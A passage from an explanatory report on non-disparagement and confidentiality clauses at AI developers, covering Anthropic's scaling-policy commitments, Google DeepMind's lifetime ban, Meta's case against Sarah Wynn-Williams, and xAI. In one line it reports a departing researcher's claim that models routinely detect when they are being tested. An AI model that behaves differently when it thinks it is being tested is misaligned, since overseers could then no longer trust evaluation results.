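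He presumably still owes Anthropic ordinary confidentiality about its unpublished work.

### Were the old agreements "unclear"?

McCandlish told people they were free to say that they had signed, and added that Anthropic regretted that some earlier agreements "were unclear on this point". Habryka replied that this seemed to be "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen expressly forbade any mention of the non-disparagement clause. Nanda agreed, saying that his own agreement had been very explicit and that he couldn't see how anyone might misread it.

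McCandlish answered that Anthropic was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". He meant that everyone could now speak, whether or not a nondisclosure clause had previously stopped them. Habryka wanted a plain statement, on the record, that Anthropic had asked people to sign such agreements, but McCandlish answered with a double negative.

Habryka was right about the wording of at least one agreement, since a promise to keep an agreement's "existence" confidential is clear. McCandlish's sentence could still be literally true, because he said only that *some* agreements were unclear, and others may well have been. But readers would naturally have concluded that the problem was loose drafting, when Nanda's contract explicitly required secrecy. Whether the sentence was a lie depends on what McCandlish knew when he wrote it. Nanda said he wouldn't be very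 surprised if McCandlish hadn't known about his agreement, which is plausible for a co-founder writing about old severance papers.

Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, revived the charge in an essay arguing that Anthropic's leadership had misled its staff and the public on several matters. He said the leadership had been deceptive about the agreements and had changed course only when the practice became public. McCandlish's date of 1 June contradicts the second claim for the standard papers, though outsiders have only McCandlish's word for that date. Samin seems to be right about people who had already signed, because the public release and the safety exception both came after Habryka's comment.

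Samin also made the new claim that at least one employee had asked Anthropic to drop the non-disparagement clause and the company had refused. During the 2024 argument, a start-up founder had defended Anthropic by saying these clauses are boilerplate. The severance templates he had received from a leading investor's HR team and from a law firm both contained a ban on criticism and a secrecy clause. Another participant accepted that unnoticed boilerplate would be a lesser fault, but thought it would be quite bad if the leadership had kept the clause after a departing employee asked to remove it. Samin describes such a refusal but doesn't identify the employee or say who turned the request down, so his claim is about as strong as Habryka's original one was before Nanda came forward. The closest thing to an answer from Anthropic is what McCandlish had already written in 2024.

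### The promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI, now includes a commitment on non-disparagement agreements. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises not to bind current or departing staff or job applicants to any ban on criticism that "could impede or discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns". If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause will not prevent the person from raising safety concerns or from disclosing that the clause exists.

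This is better than the 2024 reply for someone signing today. The safety exception has to be in the contract, where a court can read it, so she doesn't need to trust a promise not to enforce. The word "publicly" means she may speak to a newspaper as well as a regulator.

The commitment still allows Anthropic to ban criticism on any subject except safety, so much depends on what counts as a safety concern. In an essay, Samin accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken a Californian AI safety bill and of seeking investment from Gulf states. A former employee might see both as safety matters, while a company lawyer might call them politics and finance. The commitment also lets former employees disclose only that a clause exists, not its terms. It doesn't expressly release people from the broader clauses they signed before, so someone in Nanda's old position who wants to criticise Anthropic on another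 subject should still ask for an individual release.

Anthropic can also change the policy. Its board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Under earlier versions, Anthropic committed to keeping the risks from its models at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In the current version, it instead makes recommendations for the whole industry and says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still commits to the promise about employee agreements, and a person whose contract already contains the safety exception would keep it even if a later version dropped the promise.

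### Reporting a breach inside the company

Anthropic would break its own policy if it offered a departing employee an unlimited ban on criticism, and its staff could report this through a channel for breaches of that policy. In 2024 an Anthropic employee explained that staff could submit a report on an outside company's website, anonymously if they liked, and get a password to log in later and exchange messages. They could do this even after leaving.

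By default, the report went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy. McCandlish held that post at the time, so a complaint that he had misdescribed the secrecy clauses would have gone to him unless the person sent it to the board instead. Daniela Amodei, a board member and the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, handled reports sent to the board. Several readers asked for a recipient more distant from the leadership. Under the 2026 rules, Anthropic must let people send reports to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer's conduct must reach at least one board member.

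In December 2025, Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company, after OpenAI, to publish a policy on internal whistleblowing, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. It published the *RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy*, which AIWI warned is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct, including many violations of law, falls under separate policies that Anthropic had not made public. AIWI also noted that the policy's reporting channel seems to be open to research partners and outside evaluators, although Anthropic wrote the policy mainly for employees and board members.

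A former employee who uses this channel is unlikely to breach a duty of confidentiality, because she is telling Anthropic about its own affairs, but she isn't warning the public. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect her from retaliation and to tell its board if it confirms a material safety risk. The company decides whether to tell anyone outside, and says only that it "may" do so. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer before publication that he would check whether Anthropic had committed to publishing statistics on reports and their outcomes.

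Legal protections would be harder for a company to revise, and Anthropic's record on them is mixed. Transformer notes that Anthropic criticised the whistleblower protections in SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The following year, Anthropic openly supported SB 53, which defines "employees" more narrowly and sets a higher bar for the information they may disclose.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

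Few people have left Anthropic and then publicly attacked it over safety. The best-known is Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He resigned on 8 September 2026 with a post on X, and Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces most of it in Turkish. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and that neither was behaving responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the dangers, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. He added that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but admit their fears in private.

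Nanda's old clause would have forbidden nearly all of this. The current policy protects it, because it is criticism about safety.

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an Axios interview with Coxon, that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that its staff must stay for six before any equity vests. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. The headline describes him as giving up his equity, but he lost it by leaving before it vested. Anthropic did not make him choose between his shares and his freedom to speak, so his position was different from Kokotajlo's.

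Neither his post nor the interview mentions a separation agreement. Anthropic may not have offered him one, since he resigned after a short stay, or he may have turned one down or signed one with the safety exception. His case shows that a former employee can accuse Anthropic of recklessness under his own name, but not what terms the company now offers people it pays to leave.

He still owned equity in OpenAI, which he criticised in the same post, so he had more at stake there than at Anthropic. According to Mills, the post had more than 115 million views by the following day. If OpenAI wanted to break its May 2024 promise to leave vested equity alone, he would be an obvious target, but there is no report that it has interfered with his.

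He kept to opinions and general descriptions. He told Axios that models detecting when someone is testing them was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", but he didn't name a model or give a test result. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that in the future a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that he had told the Wall Street Journal much the same, and that he found the company's safety efforts sincere.

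Anthropic did not immediately comment on Coxon's departure. However, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger still worked there at the time, which suggests that Anthropic staff can be quite blunt about safety in public. His reply is weaker evidence that people can air other grievances.

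## Does Google DeepMind ban criticism for life?

Google DeepMind, the London-based AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, included a ban on criticism in the documents that some British staff signed when they joined. The ban has no end date, so as written it lasts for life. At OpenAI and Anthropic, most of the people known to have faced such a ban were given it when they were leaving.

### How the clause became public

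The dispute over the clause grew out of an argument about military work. In April 2026, Google announced a deal that lets the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow*, the contract restricts domestic mass surveillance, as well as autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. Critics inside the company doubted that these restrictions would have much effect. That month, around 600 employees petitioned Google's leaders to stay out of classified military work, Financial Express reports.

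Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, was the first person known to challenge the clause. He says he raised it in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing changed. He resigned in early October over the military work.

Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer, worked at DeepMind for three years on moving electricity through power grids more efficiently. Her last day was Tuesday 20 October, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026), which quotes the farewell letter on her website. The next day she told the BBC, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life." She still criticised its growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. The Intercept, an American news site, published a long interview with her the same day.

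Also on 21 October, Kirsch posted the clause on X, from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. IBTimes UK quotes him saying that it "forbids any criticism forever" and complaining that it had no exemption for protected disclosures. On that point it was stricter than OpenAI's General Release and Neel Nanda's agreement with Anthropic, which both exempted reports to the authorities.

Liguori's interview prompted current British staff to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984", a reference to George Orwell's novel. On 30 October a Google executive replied internally that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. The Washington Post reviewed a contract, interviewed two current employees, and published its account on 3 November with a statement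 from Google.

Liguori and Kirsch therefore spoke out nine days before Google made any known promise not to enforce the clause. They had signed it, so their choices were to keep quiet, ask Google to release them, or break their word.

### A promise made on joining

Many staff signed the clause as a condition of employment, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo kept his freedom to criticise OpenAI by refusing to sign its exit papers. Refusing to sign exit papers would not free a DeepMind researcher from this clause, because she agreed to it when she was hired.

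She also had less reason to resist it, because a new recruit wants the job and has not yet seen anything inside the company to criticise. Nanda at least got cash for his silence, while the DeepMind recruit got only the job. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reports that Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director now at Microsoft, urged the laboratory's staff in 2025 not to sign its contracts, though he was complaining about notice periods and non-competes.

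Kirsch's version was also easy to overlook, because people expect a confidentiality agreement to protect secrets and may not read it closely enough to notice that it forbids criticism too. Staff at DeepMind's London office were already organising against the military contracts by May 2026, when they launched a union drive. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) called it a bid for the first union at a frontier AI laboratory. The staff wanted Google to restore its old pledge against AI weapons, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) lists these demands. None concerns the clause, which some of the organisers may not have known they had signed.

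The same document covers both secrets and criticism, which has confused outsiders as well. Google dropped one part of the ban on criticism, and a new recruit presumably still promises to keep the company's secrets. But The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* calls the ban an NDA and reports that Google has begun removing the NDA from new contracts, which Google has not announced.

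### Who is bound by it?

Google has not disclosed how many people signed the clause. The firm evidence is Kirsch's 2024 agreement, the contract that the Post reviewed and Liguori's account of her own terms. The newsletter HR NEWS says Liguori joined in 2023, so the clause may go back at least that far, unless she signed it later. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish article on the Post's findings, says the problem affects some staff employed in Britain, so the clause may not be universal even there.

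Google's statement is the best evidence that the clause applied to more than a few people. The company said it had recently updated its terms for new hires, "which included removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". Until then, some new hires must have been signing clauses that still applied after they left.

The two people who have described their terms under their own names were a research engineer and a senior research scientist. Nobody has shown whether managers, policy staff or people in Google's other British offices have the same clause. All the known cases are in Britain. A ban this broad would be legally riskier for Google in the US, at least for non-supervisory staff, because of the labour board's 2023 ruling on the Michigan hospital's severance terms. That is a reason to expect American contracts to differ, but it doesn't establish that they do.

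Alex Turner's case doesn't settle the matter either. Turner worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years and criticised the Pentagon deal while he was still there. In an X post quoted by Fortune (2026), he said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called its terms "Shameful". He resigned in June and in July published an essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, accusing powerful people and institutions of failing to keep their ethical promises under pressure. He later named executives. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner (2026) says that Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, announced changes to its principles and later claimed they had not changed.

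A lifetime ban like Kirsch's would have forbidden all of this. But Turner's contract terms are not publicly known, so he may have had no such clause, or had one and ignored it. There is no report that Google took action against Turner, Liguori or Kirsch.

### What Google has offered

Google's two announcements leave people in different positions depending on when they joined and whether they have left.

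| | While employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| New hires on the updated terms | Ban applies | No ban |
| Current staff with the old clause | Ban applies | Ban stays in the contract, but Google says it will not enforce it |
| Former staff with the old clause | Not applicable | Ban stays in the contract, but Google says it will not enforce it |

New hires have the most favourable terms, though they still can't criticise Google publicly while they work there. Google said only that it made the change "recently", so someone who joined in the summer of 2026 would have to check her contract to see which version she has.

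For people who have already left, Google's promise is broader in one respect than Anthropic's 2024 promise, which covered only safety concerns. As NDTV and other outlets report it, Google's promise is not limited to any subject, so it should protect Liguori's complaints about military contracts as well as a warning about a dangerous model. However, the press has paraphrased the executive's message rather than published it, and an exception or condition in the original could change its meaning considerably.

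The promise is also weaker than the releases OpenAI sent to most of its former staff, because it leaves the clause in place. Employees told the Post that they wanted Google to remove the clause from existing contracts too. They want legal certainty, according to Clubic, a French technology site.

English law, which probably governs these contracts, gives them a good reason to insist. Even if a court holds Google to its promise for someone who has relied on it, the company can usually withdraw the promise for the future by giving reasonable notice. A former researcher who criticised Google in November 2026 would have a strong defence for that criticism, but a much weaker one for a book she published after Google withdrew the promise.

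A letter like OpenAI's might not fully solve the problem in England either, because English law generally requires a release given for nothing to be made by deed, a document signed with extra formalities. Google could use a deed, or agree an amendment with each employee and give something small in return. This is tedious for a large company, but Google's lawyers could draft the document once and send it to everyone.

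Google seems to have little to lose by dropping the lifetime ban from older contracts. It has already decided that new recruits don't need the ban, and it says it does not intend to use the old one. The company has not publicly explained why it would keep a clause it does not plan to use. It may not have got round to changing the older contracts, since the executive's message was only a few days old when the Post published. One employee told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". That is a guess about motive, and a lawyer's forgotten template would explain the clause just as well, though the clause might intimidate people in either case.

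### What section 43J protects

Britain's whistleblowing law voids the clause so far as it would stop a protected disclosure, whatever Google decides, and leaves the rest of it intact (Employment Rights Act 1996, section 43J). Kirsch says his clause contains no exemption for reports to a regulator, but it still can't stop one that meets the law's conditions.

Section 43J also has no penalty for an employer who writes such a term, whereas in the US the SEC fined the engineering company KBR over the wording of its agreements. A British employer can leave a partly void clause in its contracts, and the section matters only when somebody has to rely on it.

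A disclosure is protected only if it conveys information and meets the tests of public interest and reasonable belief. The Act's list of failures includes crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, damage to the environment, and deliberate concealment of any of these. The worker doesn't have to be right, and the failure can take place outside Britain.

The conditions also depend on whom the worker tells, and they are easiest to meet when she tells her employer. A report to an official regulator must fall within that regulator's remit, and she must reasonably believe it is substantially true. The conditions for going to the press are stricter still. She must not be acting for personal gain, and speaking publicly must be reasonable in the circumstances. Normally she must also have raised the matter with her employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear that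 her employer would punish her or destroy the evidence. The Act relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious failures.

Criticism of a lawful military contract fits these tests badly. Liguori said Google's push into military AI "makes me feel ashamed to work at Google". This is an opinion about a business decision and reveals no crime or danger. Glavcom's *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account, reports that she broke the restriction because she thought the information was important to the public. She may well be right, but public interest is only one of the tests.

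Kirsch's case is closer. He told the BBC that Google "seems to have no right to control or veto" what the Pentagon does with its AI. A company can lawfully sign a contract that gives it no veto, so the lack of one is not in itself a listed failure. But he also argued that current models are "not robust enough" for military use. If he had evidence that a particular system was likely to get people killed by mistake, he could say that the evidence tended to show a danger to life. A general judgement about the state of the technology would be much harder to defend.

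Liguori later made a graver charge, telling the American programme Democracy Now! on 28 October that Google was "complicit in a genocide" in Gaza. Israel denies committing genocide, and Google rejects the premise that its technology is harming civilians. Genocide is a crime, but for legal protection Liguori would need information that she reasonably believed tended to show it. HR NEWS notes that she said she knew "for sure" that Google's Gemini models had been used in war, but conceded that "we don't have an exact list" of what they had contributed to.

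No court has ruled on any of these statements, and a good lawyer could argue some of them either way. A researcher deciding whether to give an interview would have to judge this in advance, probably without a lawyer. If she judged wrongly under the old clause, she would have to rely on Google's promise.

### Google's case

Google told the BBC that it has dedicated channels for employees to raise concerns "ranging from business ethics to misconduct", and strict policies against retaliation. It told the Post that it had always encouraged "an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

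Some evidence supports this. Dozens of people criticised the clause on the company's messaging platform, and an executive answered them. Turner wrote that many colleagues joined him in expressing disappointment when he pointed out in an internal channel that the company's statements about its principles were inconsistent. Some staff have also been able to object in public. Liguori co-organised a demonstration outside the London office in February 2026, with banners reading "No AI in the kill chain", and stayed in her job for another eight months.

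A company also has a reasonable interest in settling some arguments privately. Spider's Web points out that an employee who criticises her employer is not necessarily impartial. She may misjudge a risk, know only part of the story or dislike a decision that the company was entitled to make. Readers therefore have reason to weigh her claims carefully, but this doesn't explain why she should still be barred from making them ten years after leaving, especially when her duty of confidentiality already protects the company's secrets.

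Internal channels don't always produce an answer either. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight that he thought Google could accept from the Pentagon. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and Turner says they never got back to him after more junior colleagues had reviewed it. He learned from a group on the messaging app Signal, at 11:45 at night, that Google had signed. His experience suggests that a well-connected employee with a detailed proposal can struggle to get a reply. It doesn't show that the formal reporting channels fail, because he was lobbying on policy rather than reporting misconduct.

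Liguori said colleagues were "scared of retaliation" and felt watched. Google says it does not tolerate retaliation. The clause can't be the only source of such fears, since many staff apparently discovered it only in October. Some may have remembered April 2024, when Google fired about 28 people in the US after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said it fired them for occupying offices and disrupting work, but some of them said many in the group had not entered the offices. Removing the clause would not reassure staff who fear losing their jobs.

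Kirsch's September disclosure is the most direct test of the internal route, because it was a complaint about the clause itself. He says nothing changed. Google did change its terms for new hires around that time, but has not said exactly when or why. His complaint may therefore have had some effect, but it did not free him from the clause he had signed.

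## What is known about Meta, xAI and other developers?

Since March 2025, Meta has taken legal action against a former employee, Sarah Wynn-Williams, for breaking a contractual ban on criticism with *Careless People*, a memoir of her years at the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not known to have taken such action against a former employee. Wynn-Williams was Meta's director of global public policy until 2017. She dealt with governments and never worked on AI models, but her case is still the best evidence of what a company can do with a ban on criticism. Meta published the order it obtained against her, and her own lawsuit quotes the main terms of the contract.

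### What Wynn-Williams signed

Facebook, as Meta was then called, dismissed Wynn-Williams on 24 August 2017, and she signed a separation agreement two weeks later. *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), the lawsuit she filed in a federal court in California, quotes her promise not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments to any person or entity" about the company. The promise also covered its staff, products, management and finances, and how she came to leave.

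The clause covered comments to "any person", so even a complaint to a friend would have broken it. An exception allowed good-faith opinions and comparisons with competitors as part of a later job, as long as they weren't disparaging and didn't use confidential information.

The clause also barred the company from issuing disparaging or critical statements about her. Both sides agreed to take disputes to private arbitration. Like OpenAI's release, the agreement stopped her from collecting money from claims that a government agency brought on her behalf.

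According to Eslinger (2026), in *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, Meta says the whistleblower accepted a payout of $780,000. She says she signed under duress. She was still being treated for life-threatening complications of childbirth and needed the health insurance that came with the agreement. She had also paid more than $300,000 in work expenses herself, including hotel rooms for Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and says she could be reimbursed only if she signed.

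Financial pressure alone may not be enough to void an agreement, and it was not enough for the woman who signed a waiver for ten weeks' pay. Wynn-Williams has a better argument in her expenses, because Facebook already owed her that money. She also says Meta never repaid most of it, and that this breach freed her from her own obligations. No court is known to have ruled on either claim.

### The emergency order

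Wynn-Williams's publisher, Macmillan, announced her book on 5 March 2025, less than a week before it went on sale. Two days later Meta began an arbitration against her and Macmillan and applied for emergency relief. An emergency arbitrator can make temporary orders before anyone has been appointed to decide the dispute. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing that Wynn-Williams did not attend. On 12 March he granted most of what Meta had requested.

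She says she knew nothing about the hearing because Meta had sent the notice to a defunct email address from its old staff records. Meta then sent the order itself to an address she did use. If that is right, it is a serious complaint about how Meta got the order. But later that month Gowen considered her request to lift the order and refused, so it is no longer based only on a hearing she missed.

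The order forbids her to

- make any critical comment about Meta that her agreement prohibits,
- promote the book "on a book tour or otherwise", or
- help to publish it or repeat her earlier criticisms, so far as she controls this.

She must also retract what she has already said, where she can. The order applies whether or not she believes her statements are true, and it also covers her lawyers. Gowen did not stop Macmillan from selling the book, because the publisher had never signed the agreement. The book reached number one on the New York Times bestseller list while she was forbidden to mention it.

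Gowen found that Meta was likely to succeed in its claim that she had broken the contract, and that Meta would suffer immediate and irreparable loss without an order, according to The Washington Times (2025). He did not rule on whether the book is accurate, and Macmillan pointed out in a statement to Fortune (2025) that his order "makes no reference to the claims within Careless People".

Meta has described the order as deciding more than it did. Its spokesman Andy Stone wrote that the order "affirms" that a "false and defamatory book should never have been published". More than a year later, the company said an arbitrator had "already ruled" that the book broke her agreement, according to WTOP News' *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to ‘silence’ her memoir, ‘Careless People’* (2026). In the same statement, Meta called the book "divorced from reality" and full of false claims.

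The former Meta employee's claims may be false, but Meta hasn't had to prove it. The company had not sued her or her publisher for defamation by the time she filed her lawsuit. In a defamation case, she could have defended herself by showing that what she wrote was true, but truth is no defence to a claim under her non-disparagement clause.

When Gowen refused to lift the order, he also suggested that she "is not permitted to engage in informal discussions with legislators", because they might repeat the book's contents in public. Nine days later she testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Meta would not say whether it would seek penalties for the testimony. Her complaint describes requests for penalties over festivals and similar events, not over the testimony.

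### Fifty thousand dollars a breach

In the arbitration, Meta is claiming $50,000 for every breach as liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance by contract so that nobody has to prove an actual loss. Many reports of the case describe this as a penalty she faces, but no arbitrator is known to have ordered her to pay it. At that rate, sixteen breaches would cost her more than the $780,000 she received. Meta is also asking for compensation, punitive damages and a share of her income from the book.

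In March 2026 Meta asked for separate penalties of $1,500 each, plus its legal fees, for breaking the emergency order. She had been speaking at British events about subjects such as digital warfare and AI. She says that she never mentioned Meta or the book at these events, and that she warned the organisers beforehand that she couldn't. Meta objected that other people there had referred to the book or held up a copy, and that some of the publicity showed its cover. One of Meta's lawyers had attended an event and taken photographs.

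The arbitrator now handling the main case did not decide these requests, but he gave some guidance in April. He said she had likely broken the order if she chose to appear where she knew or should have known that her book would be on sale, or that her presence would probably encourage sales. Her lawyers replied that airports and grocery shops sell the book.

On 31 May she sat in silence on stage at the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales, while two speakers discussed her situation. The organisers had taken her book off sale. One of the speakers, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, introduced her as "an author in a hostage situation", according to TechRadar's *She sat in silence as others discussed her "hostage situation"*. Meta said, "We are entitled to ask that the terms of that order be observed." In June it asked for further penalties over the festival and for an advance list of her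 future appearances.

Meta has a point about the festival, because an author who sits silently between two of the company's critics is likely to sell books, and her complaint says she was partly protesting against the order. But in her 2017 contract she promised only to avoid certain comments, and she made none at Hay. Someone reading the contract when she signed it could hardly have guessed that it might affect whom she sat beside at a festival.

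The company's matching promise has helped her little so far. Two days before the order, Stone wrote on X that Meta had fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior". This looks like the kind of statement Meta had agreed not to make, although the company may argue that she broke the agreement first by writing the book. The emergency order binds her but not Meta, so she could not answer him in public. A departing employee who asks for a mutual clause should probably consider whether they could afford to enforce it.

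### The challenge in court

Wynn-Williams sued Meta on 25 June 2026. Her law firm, Selendy Gay, wrote in *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026) that she cannot comment herself because of the order. The firm argued that the order is an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone has decided whether the law protects it. It asked the court to cancel the order, and to suspend it during the case so that she could speak.

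The judge ruled against her on 4 September because she had taken part "thoroughly" in the arbitration for more than a year before suing, according to *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026). The ruling left the order in place, but because it was based on her delay, it doesn't establish that a court would have approved the order if she had sued sooner. The arbitrator had scheduled the full hearing for October 2026, and there is no public report of a decision.

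She argues in her complaint that Meta had already promised not to do this. In 2018 the company announced that it would stop forcing staff to take sexual harassment claims to arbitration. In her book she alleges harassment by an executive, whom an internal investigation cleared in 2017. In 2022 a group of non-profits, including her own, proposed a resolution to Meta's shareholders. It would have committed the company to California's Silenced No More Act, which voids terms in separation agreements that stop people from disclosing unlawful acts at work.

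Meta's board replied that the company did not require staff to sign "employment agreements" with non-disparagement clauses that would prevent them from discussing workplace conduct. Wynn-Williams says she relied on this when she decided to publish. The complaint treats the reply as a promise not to enforce such clauses, but the board only described the agreements people sign to work at Meta, and Wynn-Williams had signed a separation agreement. Within months, Meta was offering thousands of people it had laid off agreements that banned criticism.

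### The mass layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Meta laid off 7,511 US employees between August 2022 and February 2023. It offered them extra severance pay if they signed a separation agreement, and 7,236 did, according to KGUN 9, an American television station. The agreements contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses.

On 19 July 2024 Andrew Gollin, an administrative law judge at the National Labor Relations Board, ruled that both clauses were unlawful because they interfered with employees' rights under US labour law. He applied the Board's 2023 decision on the Michigan hospital, even though Meta had begun its layoffs before that decision. Meta's agreement included a savings clause, a general statement that nothing in the agreement limits a person's legal rights. According to the law firm LCW, Gollin held that this was not enough to make the two clauses lawful. He ordered Meta to stop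 using them and to post a notice that it would no longer enforce them.

For a former employee this is potentially better than a company's promise, because a public authority would back it. But Gollin's ruling was only the first stage, and a company that loses there can ask the Board's members to review the decision. Public accounts don't establish whether the ruling still stands. Wynn-Williams's lawyers cited it as good authority in June 2026, which is weak evidence that it does, since citing it would have been risky if they knew the Board had overturned it.

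The ruling also has the same limits as the one on the Michigan hospital, and mainly helps non-supervisory staff with complaints about working conditions. Wynn-Williams had been a director with teams in two regions, and she has to argue in her complaint that she could not hire, fire or discipline anyone on her own judgment. The ruling might not help a former researcher much if they want to say that Meta released a dangerous model.

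### Meta's AI staff

Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025. The terms it asked those employees to accept about criticizing the company are not public. These terms may have been narrower than those in the agreements Gollin examined, since Meta's lawyers had more than a year to respond to his ruling.

At least one senior AI researcher has criticised Meta since leaving. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that test results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". This was more than an opinion, because it was a factual claim about how his former colleagues had tested a model. Meta is not known to have taken action against him. He may have signed no ban on criticism, or Meta may have thought that fighting one of the field's most famous scientists would do it more harm than the remark. A less prominent researcher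 could not count on the same treatment.

The Wynn-Williams case is a poor guide to what such a researcher would face. Her contract dates from 2017, a bestselling memoir is a bigger provocation than a blog post, and Meta was answering allegations about its most senior executives. The case does show that Meta was willing to act on a clause more than seven years after the person left, by which time many people assume that severance agreements no longer matter.

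Wynn-Williams says she has declined hundreds of invitations to discuss her book and lost paid work on subjects unrelated to Meta. She had the support of a major publisher and two law firms. Most people leaving an AI company have neither, and someone who reads about her case may decide that a critical post isn't worth the trouble, even if their own contract is less restrictive.

### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX and also goes by the name SpaceXAI. None of its separation agreements has become public, so there is much less to go on than at OpenAI or Google.

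xAI has stated that employees may raise concerns with government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Of the hypothetical researcher's five statements, this helps only with (d), the report to a regulator, and only for some dangers. An engineer who reported that xAI's testing was too limited to catch problems in next year's models would be describing a real risk, but probably not an imminent one. The statement doesn't mention journalists or the public, and it leaves open whether a former employee may criticise the company at all. California's SB 53 may protect more than xAI has promised, since its protections don't depend on company policy.

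Benjamin De Kraker left xAI in February 2025 and spoke publicly about why. He had posted a personal ranking of AI models by coding ability that included Grok 3, an xAI model that had not yet been released. He said the company told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he resigned. By his account, xAI considered the post a disclosure of confidential information, while he considered it an opinion. An opinion about an unreleased product can be both.

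De Kraker was still an employee when he wrote the post, so his case is about what xAI tolerated from current staff. But he later criticised the company under his own name, so either he had not signed a ban on criticism or he was prepared to break one.

xAI has gone to court over secrets. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, and accused him of taking trade secrets that would help OpenAI, where he had accepted a job. Any AI company might bring such a case, and it is no evidence that xAI restricts criticism.

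Several of xAI's founders have also left. Igor Babuschkin, one of the best known, wrote warmly about the company when he left in August 2025. His post may have been sincere, but it doesn't show whether he was free to criticize xAI, because someone who had signed a ban on criticism would have written much the same thing.

### Microsoft, Mistral, the start-ups and the Chinese companies

Nothing comparable is public about Microsoft's AI division, the French developer Mistral, or Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, two American start-ups whose founders came from OpenAI. The same is true of the main Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. No exit agreement from any of them is known to have leaked, and no former employee is known to have described, under their own name, a ban on criticism.

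This does not show that their staff are free to speak. OpenAI's threat to vested equity stayed hidden from outsiders for about five years, and Google's clause for at least two. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines have existed for less time than OpenAI's terms stayed hidden, and have had far fewer employees who could leave and talk.

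## What restrictions remain once a ban on criticism is lifted?

Once a company lifts its ban on criticism, a former employee can give her opinion of it, but often she still can't explain her reasons because the facts behind that opinion are confidential.

### The duty of confidentiality

Beth Barnes signed OpenAI's exit papers and went on to head research at METR. In 2024, after OpenAI emailed to say it would release her from the ban on criticism, she said publicly that she had never worried about financial penalties for breaking it and had assumed it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought signing had probably influenced her somewhat, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her promises.

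Barnes put confidentiality agreements first in her list of what most discourages researchers from criticising AI companies over safety. She reasoned that these agreements already forbid any criticism that relies on what a researcher saw inside the company, so a ban on criticism matters only for criticism "based on publicly available information".

Barnes may feel this duty more than most because her work depends on companies trusting her with their secrets, but others have made similar complaints. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers and still did not feel completely free to speak. According to AIWI, *A Right to Warn* also says that confidentiality agreements kept its signatories from telling the public about risks.

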